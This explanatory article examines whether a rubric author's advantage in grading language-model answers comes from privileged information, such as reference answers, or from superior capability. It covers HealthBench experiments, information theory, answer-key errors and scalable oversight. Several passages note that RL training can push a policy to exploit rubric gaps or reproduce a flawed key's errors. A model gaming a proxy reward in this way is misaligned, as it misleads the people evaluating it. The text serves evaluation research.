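# Privileged information and superior capability as sources of a rubric author's advantage

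## Rubrics, their authors and the two kinds of advantage

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. The practice comes from schools, where a teacher with forty essays to mark writes down beforehand what a good essay should contain and how many points each item earns, so that every essay is graded by the same standard. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use rubrics to grade answers that a computer program cannot check, such as medical advice or a plan for an experiment. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of this work, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric's criteria to be in plain language, have a clear structure and not depend on one another. A grader must also be able to check each criterion separately and get the same result again.

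Grading with a rubric involves three parties. The evaluated model receives a task and writes a response. The rubric author, who may be a person or another model, writes the criteria for that task. The judge, usually a model and often a cheap, fairly weak one, decides which criteria the response meets. Many tasks also have a reference answer, which people accept as correct or exemplary and can show to the author or the judge.

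A judge can also grade without a rubric, but it does so with known faults. According to Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, model judges tend to prefer long responses and their own responses, and they struggle to grade answers to questions they could not solve themselves. A good rubric removes part of that last difficulty, because the judge only has to check whether the answer contains the listed items. The rubric's author has to work out what a good answer contains, and therefore needs some advantage over the judge.

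### How a rubric becomes a score

Each criterion carries a weight. In the simplest scheme, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call explicit aggregation, the judge records c = 1 for a criterion that the response meets and c = 0 for one that it misses. With k criteria and weights w, the score is

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

or, in words, the weighted share of criteria met. Dividing by the total weight puts all tasks on one scale from 0 to 1, however long their rubrics are. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, handle these by crediting the size of the weight to a response that avoids the fault, and by dividing by the sum of all the weights with their signs removed. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser method, in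 which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

Much of the evidence on rubric authors uses HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, or nearly ten per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians worked across 60 countries and that the benchmark covers seven themes and scores responses on five axes. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) reproduces criteria for a user who has mild ear pain and some "standard ear drops" from the pharmacy. A response earns credit for explaining possible causes such as infection or earwax, and loses credit for recommending the drops without asking what they are. For 4,203 of the conversations, HealthBench also includes an ideal answer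 vetted by clinicians, so researchers can have a model write rubrics with or without seeing that answer and compare them with the physicians' rubrics.

Rubric scores also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The evaluated model, here called the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt (sixteen in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues). The judge scores each response against the rubric, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards those that did better than the rest of the group. This cycle repeats for some hundreds of steps. The method works where no program can verify the answer, but Mahmoud and colleagues stress the risk that comes from the score being only a proxy. Training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as this particular judge applies it, so a gap in the rubric can lead the policy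 to develop a bad habit.

### One task, two rubrics

In an invented task, a tank holds 600 litres, a pump adds 5 litres a minute, and a leak drains 1 litre a minute. If the tank starts empty, how long does it take to fill? The tank gains 4 litres a minute, so the answer is 150 minutes.

Suppose two authors each write a rubric for the same math problem. One has a reference answer that shows the working. The other has only the question and, unsure of its own arithmetic, writes only criteria that would suit any similar problem.

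| Weight | Author with the reference answer | Author with only the question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | States 150 minutes | States a definite time |
| 3 | Subtracts the leak from the pump's rate | Shows a calculation that leads to the stated time |
| 2 | Is easy to follow | Is easy to follow |

If the evaluated model leaves out the leak, it calculates 600 ÷ 5 = 120 and responds that the tank is full after 120 minutes. Against the rubric with "States 150 minutes", this response meets only the last criterion and scores 2/10 = 0.2. Against the general rubric, it meets all three criteria and scores 10/10 = 1.0, the same as a correct response. The judge applied both rubrics correctly. A judge able to do the calculation might notice that 120 is wrong, but no criterion in the general rubric lets it deduct points for that.

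The author without the reference answer can also solve the problem first. If it gets 150, it can write the same specific rubric, and the other author's reference answer gives no advantage. If it forgets the leak, as the wrong response did, it will write "States 120 minutes" and "Divides the volume by the pump's rate". This is worse than a vague rubric, because the wrong response now scores 1.0 and the correct one 0.2. Any current model can do this sum, so the choice between a risky specific criterion and a safe general one matters only on problems the author often gets wrong.

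### Information and capability

The author with the reference answer had privileged information, which is information relevant to grading that one party sees and another does not. (A model "sees" a text when the text is part of its input.) Reference answers are the most common kind, but hidden software tests and source documents also count. Superior capability is the ability to get more out of the same inputs. An author has it if, given only the question, it succeeds where others fail. A rubric written without seeing a reference answer is called reference-free.

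One way to tell the two kinds of advantage apart is to take away the reference answer, which removes an advantage that came from information but not one that came from capability. The reverse test, giving every author the answer, is less clear-cut than it seems, because the answer also makes up for a lack of skill. For example, a weak author that is given "150" no longer needs to do any subtraction.

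The term privileged information is older than language models. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a program that learns to recognise cancer in biopsy images. During training, an oncologist's written report on each image is also available; afterwards the program has only the image. The paper compares this with distillation, in which a large network teaches a small one. In distillation, teacher and student get the same inputs, and the teacher's advantage is that it can represent more complex patterns. With privileged information, the teacher gets richer inputs and can be much simpler than the student. Applied to rubrics, this means that an author with the right document need not be a strong model.

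Privileged information also varies in how tightly it binds. Bablani and colleagues call it hard when it leaves almost no freedom, as "the answer is 42" does, and soft when many different responses remain acceptable, as with the advice that a patient should see a mental health provider. (In their own system the rubric itself is the privileged information, and a teacher model receives it. Here the term mostly concerns what the rubric's author has seen.)

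Published systems seldom separate privileged information from superior capability. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the rubrics for their medical tasks and o3-mini write those for their science tasks. Both models are stronger than the small Qwen model they were training, and both received the reference answer along with the question. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for writing and refining rubrics, encourages users to supply as much reference material as they can, and its prompt has slots for an expert's response and step-by-step reasoning. The pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses whatever references are available. Combining the two advantages is fine if the aim is a good rubric, but it makes it hard to tell afterwards which one made the rubric good.

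One question in the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer shows this calculation but recommends about 150 as a cautious first correction, so the rubric makes "about 150 mEq" an essential criterion with the top weight of 5. An author with only the question might know the formula, and that doctors correct such cases in stages, and still have no particular reason to settle on 150. It is debatable whether so exact a figure should be essential, because errors and arbitrary choices in a reference answer carry over into the rubric. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) openly accepts a bias of this kind. To grade the writing of scientific papers, it includes a variant in which the rubric author sees the hidden human-written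 section, which tilts the scores towards the human text.

According to Scale AI's summary of its paper *Rubrics as Rewards*, reference answers may be written by a human expert or a stronger language model. When a stronger model writes them, the rubric author's privileged information is itself a product of another model's capability, saved earlier as text.

### Knowing what people want

An author can also have an advantage because it knows what the people who set the standard want, even if it has no extra document and is no better at the task. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), expert annotators wrote rubrics from the instruction alone, without seeing any candidate responses. One instruction was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The annotators' rubric rewards a response that notices the missing interest rate and asks for it. A model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic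 on an assumed rate, so a response that made up a 3% rate beat one that asked. Being better at compound interest would not have helped the model here.

Another user wanted a Java program to translate database queries from one system to another "to handle all the cases". The annotators wanted the response to state that this is impossible and list the cases it would cover, but the model's criteria required software libraries that the user never mentioned. The annotators knew something about what people expect across many tasks. This knowledge could be classed as privileged information, since the model lacked it, but nobody can supply it by attaching one answer to one question. It is also easy to mistake for expertise. When physicians write the standard, as they did for HealthBench, a model's rubric may fall short because the model knows less medicine or because it weighs things differently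 from those physicians.

### Supervising models stronger than their supervisors

The distinction matters most for scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as the problem of supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. On a superhuman task, the evaluated model outperforms every available human, so no trusted reference answer exists. A rubric author therefore cannot gain an advantage from seeing the answer, but may still have one from superior capability.

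*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation in which a model may well propose a reference answer, but humans cannot practically verify it. Experiments that use reference answers to stand in for a stronger supervisor may therefore provide little evidence about the tasks for which people want such a supervisor.

Researchers who study debate, a method in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, face the same difficulty. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) separates tasks in which only the debaters can read an article from tasks with no hidden article, where the gap is in skill and reasoning. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) acknowledges no obvious way to adjust for how much "information" or "intelligence" a method gives the judge. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no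 privileged access to the answers and relied on a stronger model instead, though they call this an imperfect stand-in for the gap between humans and a superhuman system.

When a rubric leads a judge to better verdicts than the judge would reach alone, we need evidence of how much of the improvement comes from the rubric author's privileged information and how much from its superior capability. We also need to know whether the improvement from capability persists on tasks where no reference answer is available.

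## What theory says information and capability can each supply

An experiment can measure the two advantages separately if it holds the tasks and the judge fixed and changes only the rubric's author and what that author sees. Let V(a, s) be the grading accuracy, meaning the share of correct verdicts, when author a writes the rubrics with side information s. Side information is anything beyond the question itself, and s = 0 means there is none.

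Take a weak and a strong author, each with and without a reference answer r. The information gain at a fixed author is V(a, r) − V(a, 0). The capability gain at fixed information is V(strong, s) − V(weak, s). With invented numbers:

| | Question only | With reference answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak author | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Strong author | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Capability gain | 20 points | 5 points | |

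Going from a weak author without the reference to a strong author with it adds 30 points. Information accounts for 25 of them if we hand over the reference before changing the author, but for only 10 if we change the author first. The difference between these figures is the interaction:

interaction = [V(strong, r) − V(strong, 0)] − [V(weak, r) − V(weak, 0)]

Here the interaction is 10 − 25 = −15. A negative interaction makes information and capability substitutes, meaning that an author who has one gains less from the other. A positive interaction makes them complements. For example, if the side information is a long technical paper, a weak author that cannot follow it might go from 60% to 62%, while a strong one goes from 65% to 85%, for an interaction of +18. The total advantage has a unique split between information and capability only when the interaction is zero. An experiment that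 changes the author and the information together gives only two opposite corners of the table, which is not enough to calculate the interaction.

The sign of the interaction between information and capability can also depend on the scale. If a reference raises a weak author from 80% to 90% and a strong one from 96% to 99%, the strong author gains fewer points (3 against 10) but eliminates a larger share of its errors (three quarters against half). Information and capability then look like substitutes when gains are measured in points, but not when they are measured by the share of errors removed. An author near the top of the scale can gain few points, so a negative interaction there is weak evidence that the two are substitutes.

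### What no author can recover

Information theory puts a limit on the capability gain. Its central quantity, mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, restate it, concerns a source W, data X that come from it, and anything Y that someone produces from X alone:

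I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Processing data cannot add information about its source. Here the source W is a fact on which the correct verdict depends, the data X is everything the author has to go on, and the output Y is the rubric. If X contains no information about W, neither will Y, however well the author reasons.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, apply this to judges. A user asks what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they do not settle the cost. That reply is right if the passages contain no cost information and wrong if they give a price range per square foot. A judge that cannot see the passages receives the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for different verdicts. More generally, a summary of a situation is adequate only if all situations that share it deserve the same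 verdict on every possible response.

The same goes for a rubric author. Suppose the passages give a price in 70% of such cases. An author who cannot see them does best by always requiring a price, so V(a, 0) on these replies cannot exceed 70%. A weak author may score lower because it has a poor sense of what such passages usually contain. Greater capability can therefore raise accuracy to at most 70% unless the author also sees the passages.

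A rubric author's information includes what it learned in training. A model that read the relevant paper during training can put a fact from it into a rubric without being given the paper. Kumar and colleagues call such world knowledge a second channel, though a partial and unreliable one. This complicates the test of removing the reference answer, because any advantage that remains may come from better reasoning or from information that the model learned in training and another model lacks.

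The inequality also gives no estimate of how far below its ceiling a real author or judge will fall. Kumar and colleagues did not estimate any information-theoretic quantity. Most of the quantitative predictions they drew from their theory failed, although judges did much better with the source than without it.

The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose. He used "experiment" for any observation whose probabilities depend on the unknown state of the world, so looking up an answer in an unreliable key counts. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, any expected loss achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. Later writers call the second experiment a garbling of the first if one can reproduce it by adding random noise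 to the first's result. Blackwell proved that the first experiment is more informative whenever the second is a garbling of it, and proved the converse for problems with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a new proof of the general equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Suppose one answer key to a set of yes/no questions has a 0.9 probability of being right on each question, and another has a 0.75 probability. Flipping a random 18.75% of the answers in the better key leaves 0.9 × 0.8125 + 0.1 × 0.1875 = 0.75 of them right. Someone with the better key can therefore imitate the worse one, so they never have reason to prefer the worse key. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) connects this to the data-processing inequality: garbling a signal, as the flips do here, cannot raise its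 mutual information with the state of the world or the expected utility of any agent who uses it.

An author with a question and a reference answer can always ignore the reference, so the information gain is never negative for an author that makes the best possible use of what it has. Real authors have no such guarantee, because they may rely on the reference more than they should.

Many sources cannot be ranked at all, because the value of each depends on which responses the rubric has to tell apart. For example, neither hidden software tests nor an expert's explanation of the intended design is a noisy copy of the other, so each will be better for some grading tasks. Comparing mutual information does not solve the problem. A garbled source always carries less mutual information than the original, but *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) describes sources that carry less than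 another source whatever the probabilities of the states, and are still better for some decisions.

### Answers that the question already fixes

In the leaking tank problem, the question determines the answer, 150 minutes. Under Claude Shannon's information theory, the answer has no remaining uncertainty given the question, so a reference answer adds zero bits. The reference still helps an author who would have forgotten the leak. Shannon's theory does not account for this help because it assumes that whoever receives the data can compute without limit.

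Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. For anyone unable to do so they are worth almost nothing. The measure that Xu and colleagues propose, V-information, therefore depends on the reader. (Its V stands for a set of models that the reader can choose from, and has nothing to do with V(a, s).) The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is the lowest average surprise that any model in the set can achieve:

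H_V(Y | X) = smallest average, over models f in V, of −log f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the model, having seen x, gave to the true outcome y. The usable information in X is the drop in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If the set contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

If no model in a weak set can solve a maths problem with four answer options, the best any of them can do is give each option a probability of 1/4, for a surprise of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Seeing the reference answer reduces the surprise to 0, so the reference supplies 2 usable bits. If a set includes a model that always solves such problems, the surprise is 0 with or without the reference, so the reference supplies none. This calculation takes the question as given and counts only what the reference adds, the kind of comparison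 that *Conditional probing* (2021) formalises as conditional V-information. It is close to the information gain at a fixed author, but is measured in bits of surprise instead of percentage points of accuracy.

V-information also explains how a reference-free rubric can help. If an author works out a rubric from the question alone, a judge with unlimited computing power could do the same and would learn nothing from it. A real judge benefits because the author has done work that the judge could not do, much as decryption makes a coded message useful to a reader who lacks the key. Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, which violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes the violation, arguing that processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly over words, since the inequality still holds for Shannon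 information and usable information does not obey a similar rule.

In this theory, side information never hurts on average as long as the set includes models that ignore the input, a condition Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. The value on a single case can still be negative, which according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) means that the model would have done better without the input. A language model whose prompt tells it to follow the reference may not be able to ignore it.

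Finzi and colleagues extend this idea with a measure called epiplexity. Among all programs that predict some data within a time limit, they choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and average surprise. The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with that much computing time can learn from the data. The average surprise is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to that observer, even if it is not. An extreme case is the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string has no more Shannon information than the seed, but Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time (roughly, to practical computations) finds it almost as unpredictable as a truly random string of the same length.

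Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict how rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, would look after 48 steps of a fixed rule. The starting row fully determines the result, but the models' success depended on the rule. They soon predicted one rule's results almost perfectly, made no progress on another's, and kept improving on a third's as they used more computation. Closed maths problems may differ in the same way. Some are easy for every author, some are so hard that every available author needs the answer key, and others are problems that a stronger author can solve without the key. Finzi and colleagues designed their measure for choosing training data, however, and did not test it on rubrics.

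### Where the term "privileged information" comes from

The term "privileged information" comes from research on how a teacher can help a learner with limited data. In standard machine learning, a teacher supplies only examples and their correct labels, whereas human teachers also give explanations, comments and comparisons. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) presents algorithms that can use this extra material. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) formalizes the idea by replacing the usual training pairs (x, y) of an example and its label with triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is privileged information that the learner sees only during training.

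Privileged information can make learning much faster. If some boundary perfectly separates two classes of training examples, the error of a learner looking for it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Otherwise, the learner's excess over the best achievable error shrinks only as 1/√n. According to Vapnik and Izmailov, a learner may do as well with 320 examples in the first case as with 100,000 in the second. An ideal teacher, who could tell the learner how far the best possible rule misses each example, would make the 1/n rate possible in the second case too. Real teachers don't know these amounts, but *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) gives conditions under which privileged information still makes learning much faster.

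Vapnik and Izmailov give examples of two different kinds of privileged information. One is the biopsy report mentioned earlier, which mainly makes the information in the image easier to use. The other comes from predicting the result of an operation from what doctors knew beforehand, where the privileged information includes complications during surgery that no analysis of the earlier data could have revealed. Rubric authors also receive both kinds. A worked solution to a maths problem resembles the biopsy report, and an article that only the author can read resembles the record of complications. The main difference from the original setting is that the rubric author still has the privileged information during grading and passes part of it to the judge through the rubric.

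### A reference key that is 90% correct

So far the reference has been correct. Now suppose that each task has a single correct answer, and that the reference key has the right one for 90% of tasks. An author can build its main criterion either on the key's answer or on its own. If the judge applies the criterion faithfully, the share of rubrics that demand the correct answer depends on the author's solve accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right when working alone:

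| Author's solve accuracy | Rubrics correct, own answer | Rubrics correct, key's answer | Gain from following the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 96% | 96% | 90% | −6 points |

The key stops helping once an author reaches 90% on its own. Above that level, an author who copies the key writes worse rubrics than it would have written alone. All authors who copy the key do equally well, so replacing the 60% author with the 96% author gains 36 points without the key and nothing with it. The interaction is therefore −36 points, and the two advantages are pure substitutes here.

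This is consistent with Blackwell, because the best author would not simply copy the key. A key that is less accurate than the author can still be useful if the author is free to overrule it. If the 96% author and the 90% key make independent errors, only the author is right on 0.96 × 0.10 = 9.6% of tasks, and only the key is right on 0.04 × 0.90 = 3.6%. The author is therefore right in 73% of the cases where exactly one of them is, so it should normally keep its own answer, but it can treat a disagreement as a reason to check its work. If it always found the right answer when either source had it, its accuracy would reach 99.6%.

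An imperfect answer key marks some correct responses wrong. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, while a model that has learned to reproduce the key, including its errors, scores 100%. Reinforcement learning with this key as the reward would lower a policy's accuracy from 96% towards 90%.

Whether the key also puts models in the wrong order depends on how their errors relate to the key's. If the errors are independent and the key is 90% accurate, a model of accuracy p scores 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) on yes/no questions, which still rises with p. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) gives the worst case, in which models are right on every question the key gets right, and on some others too. Suppose the key has correct answers to 90 of 100 yes/no questions. A model that gets those 90 and 2 more right scores 98, because it shares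 the key's remaining 8 errors. One that gets 96 right scores 94, and a perfect one scores 90, so the key ranks the three in reverse order of accuracy. Dorner and colleagues produced such a reversal using the answers of GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, as the key. They compared Claude Sonnet with two artificial models that they made by correcting some of Claude's errors.

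*BigO(Bench)* (2025) suggests that this is not the usual case, arguing that label errors change rankings only in specific circumstances, such as when the models were trained on data with the same errors. It also cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, with 10% wrong in QuickDraw, a set of drawings. A key that is 90% correct is therefore realistic, though towards the low end of accuracy. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in established sources, such as the maths set GSM8K, also reappear in later benchmarks that treat the old labels as correct.

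Some models are now accurate enough that errors in the answer key distort their scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) studied picking the dictionary sense of a word in context. Models flagged suspicious entries in the existing key and three lexicographers reviewed them, which led to 211 corrected labels and the removal of 56 unanswerable items. The best model scored 95.6% on the corrected version. Under the old key, a model that "misses" a mislabelled item is "penalized for being right", as the paper puts it. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced 42% to 48% of the errors counted against the five most accurate models to images with suspect labels. The key is still clearly more accurate than the best model in *TamilEOT* (2026), which covers detecting when a caller has finished speaking. It estimates that its labels are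 97.1% accurate, while its best model scores 86.13%.

The example leaves out tasks with many acceptable answers, where even a correct reference can mislead, as Kumar and colleagues found in news summarisation. The example also leaves out how often a judge accepts wrong responses, which likewise depends on the solve accuracy of whoever supplied the answer.

### Judges no more accurate than the model they grade

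If an evaluator does not trust a judge, people can supply true labels for a small sample of responses and use them to correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger one. The usual procedure takes the judge's average score on the large sample and adds the average difference between true and judged scores on the small one. Dorner and colleagues asked how many true labels this can save. Let b be the evaluated model's true accuracy, and let A be the judge's agreement rate, or the share of responses on which its verdict matches the truth. They prove that if

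0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

then no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. If 1,000 labels would give the desired precision without a judge, then at least 500 are necessary with one, even if the judge grades millions of responses.

The proof uses ρ, the correlation between true and judged scores. Judge verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). When the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the factor is at most 2. For example, suppose the evaluated model is 90% accurate, and the judge rejects every wrong response but also one in nine correct ones. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time and ρ² is 0.44, so the factor is at most 1.8. At best, about 556 true labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 1,000 true labels alone.

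A judge can also have a high agreement rate and still be useless. If 90% of this model's responses are correct and a judge accepts a random 90% of them, it will agree with the truth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and its average score will exactly match the model's true accuracy. But its verdicts contain no information about which responses are correct, so they don't reduce the number of labels needed.

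The theorem assumes that scores are either right or wrong, and that the evaluator draws the sample uniformly and wants an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy. It also assumes that the correction method treats the judge as a black box and does not model which kinds of questions the judge gets wrong. For judges that report probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for the standard correction method. On MMLU, the possible saving from right-or-wrong verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a different method, which builds the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection into the estimate. An evaluator who reliably knows those rates from elsewhere has information that the theorem does not allow for.

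The most important assumption here is that the judge is no more accurate than the model. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's errors, the limit for the standard method rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors could make a set of labels as useful as one up to four times its size. A rubric can raise the limit by making the judge more accurate, whether the improvement comes from the author's information or its capability. Grading may also be easier than the task itself. For example, finding two primes that multiply to a given large number is hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible on such tasks, even with the strongest models. The original limit applies again when a new model outperforms both the rubric's author and the judge, and its responses are as hard to check as to produce.

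### Two classes of task

These results suggest dividing tasks by where their answers come from. In some tasks, such as a closed maths problem or a program with a complete specification, the inputs determine the answer. A reference answer then saves the author work, and V(a, 0) can in principle rise to 100% as the author improves. As it does, the information gain falls to zero if the reference is correct, but it can turn negative if the reference is flawed and the author copies it. Information and capability are substitutes on such tasks, at least once the author can understand the reference.

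For other tasks, the answer depends on facts outside the inputs, such as what a hidden article says or what a patient's blood test showed. V(a, 0) then has a ceiling below 100%, however capable the author is. A more capable author may still make better use of a document, so capability and information can be complements. Personal and professional preferences are often outside the inputs too. For example, the cautious first dose in the sodium bicarbonate question reflects a clinical judgement that the question does not determine.

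Many rubrics mix the two classes, so the division works better for single criteria than for whole tasks. An author can derive "subtracts the leak from the pump's rate" from the question, but to write "matches the dose in this hospital's protocol" the author must have the protocol or remember it from training. A task can also belong to the computable class even if no existing author can do the computation. A reference answer would then help, but someone has to be capable enough to produce it.

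## Experiments that vary what the rubric author sees and which model it is

Gunjal and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to filling the table of weak and strong authors, with and without a reference answer. In each run they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 to 4,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Between runs they changed the author of the rubrics and what that author had seen. They tested every trained policy on 1,000 other conversations, using the physicians' rubrics. V(a, s) is therefore the trained policy's score here, which measures the rubric less directly than the judge's accuracy would.

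| Rubric author | Reference answer | Policy's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Not shown | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B | Not shown | 31.1% |
| Qwen-72B | Not shown | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not shown | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | Not shown | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o | Not shown | 34.2% |
| o3-mini | Shown to author | 35.9% |
| Physicians | – | 34.8% |
| No rubric | Not shown | 23.9% |
| No rubric | Shown to judge | 31.7% |

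Only o3-mini wrote rubrics both with and without reference answers. Its rubrics led to a score of 35.9 with them and 32.4 without, an information gain of 3.5 points. Scores for the six authors without references ranged from 31.1 to 34.2, so choosing the best of them over the worst raised the score by 3.1 points, almost as much as the reference answers did. GPT-4o, the best of the six, scored 1.8 points higher than o3-mini without references, which is about half of the information gain. The physicians' rubrics led to a score 0.6 points above GPT-4o's and 1.1 below that of o3-mini with references.

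Both differences are small compared with the gain from having a rubric at all. Qwen-7B saw nothing extra and is a weaker model than the judge, GPT-4o-mini. When each graded without a rubric in a related experiment, the policy trained on Qwen-7B's marks scored 22.0% and the one trained on GPT-4o-mini's scored 25.3%. Qwen-7B's rubrics still raised the policy from 23.9% to 31.9%, which is 8 of the 12 points between no rubric and the best rubrics. Replacing Qwen-7B with o3-mini added 0.5 points, and showing o3-mini the references added the other 3.5.

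This may be because a written list makes the judge look for the same specific items in all sixteen responses to a prompt. The test also favours this kind of training, since a policy that has learned to cover many items will do well when graded against a list. But the criteria have to suit the prompt. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, did worse than prompt-specific rubrics in the main experiments.

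When the judge marked each response directly against the reference answer, the policy reached 31.7% (last row of the table), slightly less than with Qwen-7B's reference-free rubrics. The same kind of reference helped more when a capable author first turned it into criteria.

### How far to trust the 3.5 points

Gunjal and colleagues report no error bars for these scores. In another part of their paper, a policy trained on o3-mini's rubrics with references scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%, in what looks like nearly the same set-up. That 1.3-point difference is more than a third of the information gain. Among the Qwen models used as rubric authors, the 7B model did better than the 32B one, which also suggests noise.

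*Rubricon* roughly indicates how much of this could come from the choice of test questions. It compared two policies trained on different rubrics, using 500 held-out HealthBench prompts, and estimated a standard error of 0.57 points for the difference. With similar precision, a gap of 3.5 points would be far too large to explain by the choice of questions, but the 0.8-point gap between the two Qwen authors would not. This standard error excludes variation between training runs of the same policy, which only repeated runs could measure.

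The six rubric authors also span a narrow range of capability. The strongest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and none comes close to a leading model of 2026. GPT-4o never wrote rubrics with references, so the interaction between information and capability is unknown. If references had brought GPT-4o to the same 35.9% as o3-mini, its gain would have been 1.7 points and the interaction 1.7 − 3.5 = −1.8, so the two advantages would be substitutes. If GPT-4o had gained the full 3.5 points, the interaction would have been zero.

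The references were probably HealthBench's own clinician-vetted answers, and the test rubrics come from physicians who worked on the same benchmark. A rubric author who reads such an answer learns some medicine, but also what these particular clinicians consider worth mentioning. Part of the 3.5 points could come from knowing the clinicians' preferences.

Two results weaken this objection. The physicians' own rubrics did not train the best policy, as they should have if matching the physicians' taste were all that mattered. The vetted answers are also poor summaries of what the physicians wanted. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had a model grade 300 of HealthBench's human-written answers against the physicians' rubrics, and the answers earned only about 37% of the available points. When Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy to imitate expert answers directly, it scored just 20.4%. These references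 are therefore far from complete, and a rubric author has to add a good deal to them.

The shared source is a bigger problem for a second experiment in the same paper, which involved no training. Judges of various sizes had to pick a clinician-vetted answer over a copy that o3 had deliberately made worse. They did best with rubrics written from reference answers, less well with reference-free rubrics, and worst with no rubric. If the reference was the vetted answer, the rubric's author had already seen the response that the judges were supposed to pick, and the result is weak evidence of how well such a rubric would work on responses its author had not seen.

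### Newer authors

In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of rubric authors, using a different measure. They took 700 questions from medicine, finance, law and research, all with expert-written rubrics, and collected eight models' responses to each. They ranked the eight responses once with the expert's rubric and once with a rubric by a model that saw only the question. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation was 0.15 for rubrics by the small Qwen3-4B, 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3.2's, 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 0.43 for GPT-5.2's. On the medical questions alone, all from HealthBench, it ranged from 0.07 for Qwen3-4B to 0.31 for GPT-5.2.

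The model that writes the rubric matters a good deal when the range of models is wide, though the much narrower range in *Rubrics as Rewards* made little difference. The comparison is flawed because GPT-5.2, Claude and DeepSeek also wrote some of the responses. If GPT-5.2's rubrics favour its own response and the experts also rank that response highly, the agreement partly reflects self-preference.

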